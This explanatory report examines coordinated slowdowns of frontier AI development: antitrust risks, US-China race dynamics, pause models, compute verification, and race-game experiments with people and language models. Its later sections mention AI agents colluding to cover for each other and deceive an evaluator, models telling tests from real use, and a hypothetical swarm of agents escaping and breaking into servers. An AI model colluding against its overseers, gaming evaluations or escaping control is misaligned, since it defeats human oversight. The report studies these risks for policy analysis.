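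Felstead compares the legal risks of several versions of coordinated pausing. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk, because a violation requires an agreement. A signed pact to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but a failed test at one company would still reduce another's output, so a court might treat the contracts as an agreement between the companies.

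A pause that is both effective and legal is hard to design. A company that worries about being the only careful one wants binding commitments, notices, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

A court might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an engineers' association defended its rule against competing on price by arguing before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers would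 still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by customers and states.

The first such lawsuit came within days of the September endorsements. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), it alleged that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. Public statements can cause legal trouble, even though similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to prove an agreement and supporting an essay is not the same as signing a contract. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had described on a call with investors the terms on which it would end a price war. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, although it did not allege that the rival had accepted. A company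 head who says "we will pause if they do" also makes a conditional offer, but about safety rather than prices.

European Union law covers such agreements even more explicitly. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". It can apply to American companies whose agreements affect the European market, and fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. An agreement is exempt if the companies can prove that it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and does not eliminate competition. A pause that included every leading developer might fail the last condition.

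Companies have used cooperation over safety to avoid competing on it. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement with Daimler on AdBlue, a fluid that removes pollutants from diesel exhaust. The carmakers had agreed on the size of their AdBlue tanks and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. In 1969, the US government accused American carmakers of jointly holding back pollution controls, and they settled. Both cases concerned delays to safety technology, not to the dangerous technology itself. AI developers who agree on how much testing is enough may similarly choose too little, and then none of them has a reason to do more.

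### Safer legal routes

A standards body is less risky because it can define a good test without deciding when anyone releases a model. US law limits the damages that qualifying standards bodies can face, but this protection does not cover the companies that take part. A standards body must still treat outsiders fairly. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people acting in its name misused its boiler safety code to harm a competitor's product. The authority that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning would therefore carry less legal risk if independent experts wrote its tests. If it started to set dates or speeds, it would face the same legal problem as a pause.

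Companies can also ask the authorities about a plan in advance. The US Department of Justice can tell a company whether it intends to challenge the plan, and the European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026, they had opened a joint inquiry into such cooperation, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. Felstead wants new guidelines on when courts should judge a pause by the rule of reason. But guidance describes only what the agencies plan to do, so customers and state governments could still sue.

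Congress could go further by creating an exemption from competition law. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead suggested modeling it on the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. An exemption for sharing information would cover warnings about dangerous capabilities. To protect a pause, Congress would also have to let companies act together on those warnings.

The government can also organise the agreement itself. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved plan have a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such an agreement would need the White House's support. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was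 considering whether to give the September accord legal force, but the accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

The legally safest solution is a law that requires all frontier developers to stop at a given threshold, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Companies can also lobby for such a law together without breaking the Sherman Act. In June, Felstead thought legislation was the least likely route in the near term. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton reports that they plan to make AI regulation a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto whatever they passed.

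### Whether safety needs an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", suggesting that the companies were trying to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (October 7, 2026), Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse but accepted that safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure.

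On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to several contributors. The two main possible answers were that existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion, and that the agencies should give clearer guidance.

The disagreement over an exemption from competition law is partly about what the companies want to do. They can share jailbreaks, agree on tests or hire the same evaluator without limiting anyone's output, so the case for exempting these activities is weak. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of an investigation may deter even this useful cooperation, but clear guidance could reduce that fear. A binding agreement to stop training is much closer to what the law forbids, and guidance would not remove the risk of private lawsuits. For such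 an agreement, Felstead favours a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption, with conditions that keep companies from using safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

### Objections to pacing

The suspicion that a joint slowdown is meant to protect the leading companies from competition has some force. Companies that stop training together save billions of dollars while they go on selling their existing models, and none of them needs to fear a better product from the others. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a fall the week before, but it gives no sign that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement also came as the company faced growing criticism from the AI safety community.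 Supporters of pacing can reply that Amodei's rules would apply only at the frontier, so smaller companies could keep developing while the leaders waited, and would catch up. The rules would protect the leaders more if newcomers needed expensive licences long before their models became dangerous.

A related complaint is that companies should not decide how fast a technology that affects everyone develops. Amodei largely agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single defector could endanger the public. The employees who signed the July statement also appealed to the government rather than to their employers. Companies would still have a lot of influence over the details, since they know the most about the models and have proposed the first measures. Cohen argues that the public therefore needs AI expertise that AI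 companies do not own.

Companies that are serious about slowing down could do so now, because competition law does not stop a company from delaying its own models. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed models. The Anthropic Institute argues that a company pausing alone would only change who was in front, and that the least careful developers might catch up. This is a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a weaker one against waiting somewhat longer than the 14 days Anthropic chose, which is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, interpreted the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says the period may grow, and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

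Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not accept that competent work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Supporters of an international ban accept that it would be costly for industry and financial markets, but think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

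Amodei replies in his November essay that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first or the world to lose its benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely (Amodei). He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Pacing and a ban may differ less in practice than this suggests. If nobody knows how to pass a capability threshold safely, it works like a ban until someone does, but it barely slows companies down if they can meet it with a few more weeks of testing.

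## Developers and countries outside the agreement

A law that slowed every American developer would not slow developers in China. Amodei acknowledged this in September, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). He wrote that democracies can slow AI only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian countries allows, and that if they slow it further, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Any group of developers that agrees to hold back has the same problem, because its members give up part of their advantage over everyone who didn't join.

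Some outsiders are American. The planners of the Standards Authority did not expect Meta or many open-source developers to take part at first. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* therefore treats pacing within the United States and pacing across the world as separate tasks. Congress can bind a reluctant American company, but binding a Chinese company requires an agreement between governments.

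### How much time a lead can buy

The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it put the gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, at about three months. Both estimates are now old for this field, and they leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, from May 2026, says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but Chinese developers are "not far behind" on the models themselves, though it gives no figure in months.

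If the members of an agreement slow to half speed while outsiders continue at their usual speed, the members lose half a month of their lead every month.

| Members' speed | Time until a three-month lead is gone | Time until a seven-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 30 months | 70 months |
| 75% of normal | 12 months | 28 months |
| 50% of normal | 6 months | 14 months |
| Complete stop | 3 months | 7 months |

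A seven-month lead gives the members seven months of extra time for safety work, however they spread out the slowdown. A single six-week delay by every American frontier developer would use up about a fifth of that time. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, which is 5 to 17 months more than this lead would allow. Those additional months would have to come from a longer lead or from Chinese restraint.

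The arithmetic may be too pessimistic, since outsiders learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on their models' output, so they may slow down when the members do. If outsiders slow down by 40 percent as much as the members, a seven-month lead lasts 23 months at half speed instead of 14. The members may also be able to slow down somewhat without shrinking their lead. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If other American developers have sped up as much and Chinese developers have not, the Americans could return to their earlier pace and keep their current lead. But if Chinese developers have sped up as much, any slowdown by the Americans alone would shrink it.

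### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

On the day Amodei published his September essay, David Sacks promoted the argument that slowing down lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took the same side. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had used this argument against the 2025 call to ban superintelligence, pointing out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, about a month earlier.

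Amodei accepts the premise, but wrote in his September essay that a modest, coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the American lead. Preserving that lead during a slowdown depends heavily on keeping advanced chips out of China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

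Export controls make it easier for the United States to slow down, but they also make a joint slowdown less attractive to China. In his essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). To China, agreeing to slow down while the United States is ahead and controls the supply of chips could look like agreeing to stay in second place.

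Some people who build Chinese models are distrustful too. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that other companies' models would still develop even if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him as saying that he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is one engineer writing on a personal blog, but his reasoning is close to that of American company heads who say they can't slow down alone.

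A third view is that racing is self-defeating. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a technology powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage would also be powerful enough to escape that state's control, and that the prospect of such an advantage could provoke its rival into war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related argument against Amodei, asking why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if AI matters more than factories, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. If AI matters less than that, a small lead on a frontier model may not bring military domination. Bauschard nevertheless agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

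### A model in which states choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when a state would pause out of self-interest. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

The researchers model two states that each choose to race or to pause. Based on surveys of AI experts, they assume that a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. A pausing state that wins faces no such danger. A safe victory is worth 1, and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a disaster, both states lose C. A state is more likely to win if it starts ahead, and racing improves its chances against a pausing rival.

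Take two equal states, with W at 1 (the winner takes everything) and the uncertainty about who wins at the lower of the two levels that the researchers consider. A state that races against a pausing rival then wins 82 percent of the time. If C is 3, the expected payoffs are:

- 0.50 for each state if both pause
- 0.33 for a state that races while its rival pauses
- −0.03 for each state if both race
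- −0.19 for a state that pauses while its rival races

This is a stag hunt. Under the formula for the trust threshold, a state should pause if it is at least 48 percent sure that its rival will pause. If C were 1, racing against a pausing rival would be worth 0.57, and both states would race.

The next table, calculated from Roussel and colleagues' formulas, shows how the outcome depends on C and on the frontrunner's chance of winning when both states make the same choice.

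| Frontrunner's chance | Both race | Trust decides | Only the frontrunner pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The bottom row shows the outsider problem at its most severe. A state that is far ahead has little to gain by taking risks, so it pauses, and the state behind uses the pause to try to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". A smaller winner's advantage (W) makes pausing easier. If W falls to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a pause once C exceeds 0.8. Greater uncertainty about who would win also makes pausing easier.

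The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that states can consider the gap between losing the race and a disaster larger than the gap between winning and losing. The second is that a state that pauses can still win. It has an 18 percent chance against an equal rival that races, and the danger disappears if it wins. If it could not win, the risk of disaster would be 15 percent whether it raced or paused. Racing would then be worth 0.43 more than pausing, however large C was, and no state would pause alone.

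That second assumption also makes the "moratorium" in the title less strict than it sounds. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence first, but does so safely. The pause resembles a slowdown more than a lasting ban, and it assumes that extra time makes the technology safe.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, because expert warnings in 2023 led to an international summit and new safety institutes. But governments can set up institutes and still race just as hard, so this is weak evidence that they now fear disaster more than losing.

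### A model in which shared danger deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. This is the model behind Kapelko's proposal for a broker. In the example used there, a disaster cost each side 100, and both rushed once the technology's value V passed about 21, although going first was only worthwhile above 47. If a disaster costs each side D instead, the expected payoffs are

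first: 0.64V − 0.2D − 10

second: 0.16V − 0.2D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a side compares them. With D at 1,000, the first mover expects to gain only if V is above 328, but the rush still begins when V reaches 21. A greater danger therefore widens the range of V in which both sides rush despite expecting a loss, and it doesn't slow the race.

Tan contrasts the AI race, in which waiting offers no protection, with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not attack can expect to survive if its rival does not attack either. Under deterrence, the harm a war would do weighs against attacking but not against waiting, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

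The race gets worse if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose the winner takes everything, D is 100, and a state believes its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe but its rival's only 70 percent. Going first is worth 0.8V − 20 to this state and going second is worth −30, so it would rather go first even if the technology had almost no value. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the people most worried about a catastrophe may have the strongest reason to race. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified their part in the race this way.

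All of this assumes that somebody is about to deploy. Each side can choose only whether to go first or second, and neither can make both wait. If an agreement held both back until the chance of a safe release rose from 80 to 90 percent, each side's expected loss from a disaster would fall from 20 to 10 (with D at 100), and the size of the disaster would matter again. Roussel and colleagues find room for restraint because they include this joint option. Tan says that models with a cooperative outcome describe the period before a race begins, but that the AI race is already under way.

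Which model fits better depends on whether the United States and China could each believe the other was waiting. Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work and prefers to change the payoffs, for example by making developers pay a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate. If states used deposits, someone would have to hold the money and decide when to keep it, so this would also need an agreement.

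### What the two governments have agreed

China was one of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two countries held another dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the governments had agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News reported in *China and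 the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the U.S.-China AI channel was meant to let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. He added that the talks should protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or how an alert would be handled.

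If a swarm of agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese servers, China might mistake this for an attack, and a quick warning through the channel could prevent retaliation. How quickly the American government could send that warning would depend partly on how soon the company reported the accident. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay but still asked the United States to keep its export controls. The channel does not provide a way to confirm that either country is restraining its developers.

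Official statements offer some common ground. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. In January 2025, China's vice premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that nobody can press the accelerator with confidence without working brakes. Such remarks are easy to make, and China continues to build more capable models.

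Scientists have gone further in unofficial meetings. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Their statements do not bind any government, but negotiators could start from definitions that experts on both sides have already accepted.

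### Checking a rival state

An agreement to slow down would need a way to catch cheats. Inspectors could look at three things.

| Check | What it can show | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether a country has the computing power for a forbidden training run | Smuggling chips or hiding some of its own production |
| Inspecting data centres | Whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers | Using undeclared sites or disguising the work |
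| Testing models | Whether a model exceeds an agreed limit | Showing inspectors a weaker model |

Counting chips reveals the fewest secrets, but the count has to be accurate. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which California's law starts to apply, then takes about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If a country has a million such chips and inspectors may be wrong by 5 percent, it could hide 50,000, more than enough for that run. A run ten times as large would need 320,000 chips and be much harder to hide. A limit on very large training runs is therefore easier to verify than a limit on moderate ones. Inspectors also can't tell from a chip count whether a developer is using an existing model to automate its research.

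Monitoring can create a new danger late in a race. Tan expects monitoring to calm a leader that can see its rival is far from being able to deploy, but a laggard that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a promise to share the winnings, so that coming second is tolerable.

Chatham House, a British think tank, judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both the United States and China at present. The United States sees no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and it currently prefers to shield companies from regulation. China cannot accept rules that would give outsiders access to confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. American companies would probably object to such access too, since Anthropic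 withholds its models' architecture even from METR. Confidentiality is an obstacle mainly to inspecting data centres and testing models. Counting chips would avoid much of this problem, though China would still have to disclose how much computing power it has.

Chatham House also considers international bodies too weak to enforce an agreement, and says countries increasingly disagree about basic facts, including how serious the risks are. It thinks a lasting system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. Tan doubts that even a limited disaster would be enough, because the winner of the race would still take everything. The Hugging Face break-in was a very small test of whether a crisis leads to cooperation. Two months after OpenAI revealed it, the United States and China agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but did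 not agree to slow down.

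## Laboratory experiments and simulated races

In a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same race many times, change one condition and record every choice. Real events happen only once, so nobody can test whether a worse accident in the summer of 2026 would have led to a slowdown.

### People playing the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to play the two-company race game described earlier. About 340 finished, and most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each participant received £2 for taking part, and the 100-point prize for winning was worth another £2. The screen showed both players' progress, previous choices and accumulated risk.

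The researchers registered their predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk of a setback was 0.9 than when it was 0.6. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe.

The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 0.6 and 56.4 percent at 0.9, even though a winner who played Unsafe at these average rates would lose everything about a third of the time at 0.6 and about half the time at 0.9.

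After seeing the first results, the researchers added a condition with a maximum risk of 0.1. Participants in this group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69 percent of the new group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 0.6 group and 43 percent of the 0.9 group. The difference was no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk, and accounting for partners' influence on each other. Differences between the groups' participants may therefore explain part of the gap.

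### Does restraint invite restraint?

After finding no support for either registered prediction, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that participants made after the first round. The clearest was that the odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. At the average rate of unsafe play, participants would choose Unsafe roughly 46 percent of the time after a rival's Safe move and 66 percent after an Unsafe one.

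If one move caused the other, a company that opened with restraint could expect more restraint in return, although its rival would still choose Unsafe nearly half the time. But the experiment can't show causation, because nobody assigned the moves at random and each choice depends on everything that happened before it. A different analysis, which accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, found a weaker link that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Researchers could test for causation by having a computer play the rival and choose its opening move at random.

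The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, although it gives the paper its title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of that player choosing Unsafe next. This result was only just significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. An analysis that estimated a single effect of race position across all situations found no significant effect.

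Part of the difficulty is that unsafe play itself puts people ahead. Pham and colleagues calculated from the same data that winners had chosen Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Leaders may therefore be people who take risks anyway, which would hide any increase in caution from being ahead.

People who opened with Unsafe were also more likely to choose it later. In the simplest analysis, their odds of doing so were about a third higher, but the link was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for later moves and positions. An unsafe opening could lead to more unsafe choices later in the race, or it could just reflect a player's existing tendency to choose Unsafe.

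The participants could see almost everything their rivals had done, and still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This suggests that seeing a rival's past conduct isn't enough by itself to make people careful. But no group played with the information hidden, so the result doesn't show whether transparency helped.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the game. In the two-player races, each model played against a copy of itself. The table compares five of the models with people and with Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population. The figures for people leave out the first round.

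| Player | Unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.1 | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, chose Unsafe 33 and 22 percent of the time in the first five rounds. Opus 5 responded to risk most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always when the risk was low and almost never when it was high.

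The rival's last move mattered much less in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's choices than people's, even though their averages were very similar. When Pham and colleagues used five facts about the game to predict each player's next choice, that move carried 48 percent of the weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51 percent, although it chose Unsafe far less often than they did.

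The human participants also varied more than the Opus 5 players. Software that grouped players by their first five rounds found eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the humans, while every Opus 5 player that the software could classify followed one of two. An experiment that used copies of one model to represent several companies would therefore miss much of the variety among human players.

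Before interpreting these results as strategy, Pham and colleagues tested whether a model could follow the game. They put 685 questions to a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37 percent of the time, updated it correctly after a move 22 percent of the time, and got expected payoffs right 17 percent of the time. A model like this can give a valid answer, "Safe" or "Unsafe", without correctly tracking who is winning.

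The same model's choices also changed with the wording. When the researchers kept the rules but changed the story around them, its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third. They also replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. Which letter meant Safe should not matter to a player who understands the game, but six of the stories led to different play from a plain description of the game when P meant Safe, and none did when Q meant Safe.

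When the researchers gave the larger set of models invented personalities, describing a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured appetite for risk was almost unrelated to their choices. The models were largely following an instruction, so their play is weak evidence of what a cautious or reckless executive would do.

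Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players, using only the two small OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84 and 87 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so the races can't isolate the effect of adding players.

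These results do not show that language models are bad at strategy in general, because the main test of understanding covered only one small model. None of the seven models took that test, so the researchers could not rule out that they were also losing track of the race.

None of these players could talk to each other. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) examined communication in a different game, in which language models repeatedly chose whether to attack and any attack ended the game. When the models could exchange messages, their private reasoning focused more on reciprocity and maintaining trust. They used the messages to propose informal rules and recall past cooperation, but some also used them to assert dominance or justify attacking first.

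### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises give players far more than two choices. Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge and Oxford first developed in 2018, has four teams, two representing the governments of the United States and China and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort, and it can keep these decisions secret. The race ends when teams deploy "radically transformative AI", and a roll of the dice then helps determine whether the system is safe.

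*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 game sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, about 200 hours of play. A session usually had 8 to 12 players. The three main facilitators collected their impressions separately, then sorted them into common themes with the help of a colleague who had not run any of the games.

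They give no figure for how often players cooperated, but report that only a "few games" had an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and that teams commonly broke these agreements. Companies found narrower cooperation easier, and often set up joint safety projects in the middle of a game. In almost every game, at least one team championed safety.

Governments usually brought about agreements to hold back, by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Even then, American companies often kept the final say on deployment. The companies spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it in their own research until near the end. Few teams prioritised audits.

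In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed over imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well. Some games included a pause earlier in development, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say these games often turned out better. Players may have found it easier to pause before the most advanced AI was within reach.

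These results partly reflect the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. They also made it harder for the American team to nationalise a company, by adding checks for opposition in Congress or the courts, so it is not surprising that top-down control worked better in China.

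When teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each one privately whether it would comply or cheat. The question modelled a real temptation, but it may also have given some players the idea of cheating. Sessions also end after a few hours, so a team that cheats on the last turn doesn't risk any future dealings with the other teams.

The same three people helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the analysis. They regularly compared notes, so their impressions are not independent. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and otherwise relied largely on memory. Most players came from Europe or North America, and many worked in AI or were training to. All five conference sessions were held at effective altruism events, and members of that movement tend to worry about AI risk. Their refusal to delay is more striking because one might expect such players to be unusually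 careful, but they also knew that nobody would be hurt.

### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player defects because it can't make its rival's choice depend on its own. That changes if each player can see how the other will decide. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with short computer programs that read each other's code before they choose. Two programs that cooperate get 2 points each, and two that defect get 0. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1.

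The simplest program of this kind cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies get 2 points each. If one player rewrites its program to defect, the programs no longer match, so the other program defects too and the player who made the change gets 0.

This is fragile, because even a harmless difference in the code ends the cooperation. A program called DupocBot instead cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each copy's choice depends on a proof about the other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both programs would find it and cooperate, so its conclusion would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement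 itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists.

Duclaux and colleagues put eight programs into a simulated population in which the more successful ones became more common. When all code was visible, every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. This result rests on an assumption about the outcome of two pairings, which depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, about 96 percent of populations reached full cooperation.

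The researchers then gave the programs only partial information, as probabilities about which program they were facing. Apart from narrow exceptions, more information led to more cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in the populations.

Partial information can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a program cooperates unless it discovers that its rival is going to defect, and never mistakes a cooperator for a defector. If it discovers a planned defection with probability q, the rival scores 3(1 − q) points on average by defecting and 2 by cooperating. The rival therefore does at least as well by cooperating if q is at least one third.

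Shared information helps only if it reveals cheating. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what they do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. Publishing hundreds of pages about its safety work would not help if a developer could cut its tests without changing anything its rivals see. The researchers give the example of testing a program from the outside. This discourages cheating only if the program can't tell the tests from real use, and some AI models already can.

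Duclaux and colleagues call the cooperation collusion because it could undermine oversight. Developers increasingly use some AI agents to check others, and agents that can predict each other well enough may cover for each other instead of reporting problems, as OpenAI's agents worked together to trick their evaluator. The researchers would therefore like these agents to know less about each other. Between companies, the same mechanism could support an agreement to test thoroughly or an agreement to keep prices high, and more transparency would make either one easier to maintain.

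### How close these settings come to a release decision

| Setting | Who decides | What they know | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race game with people | One person, within two minutes | The exact risk and the rival's past choices | A few pounds |
| Race game with language models | Copies of one model | The same, if they can follow the game | Points |
| Intelligence Rising | Usually two or three people, in a session of about four and a half hours | What other teams announce and what spies find out | A game |
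| Programs | Fixed code | Some or all of the rival's code | Points |
| A company's release | Executives, with pressure from staff, investors and the law | An uncertain danger and little about rivals' private work | Revenue, reputation and perhaps other people's lives |

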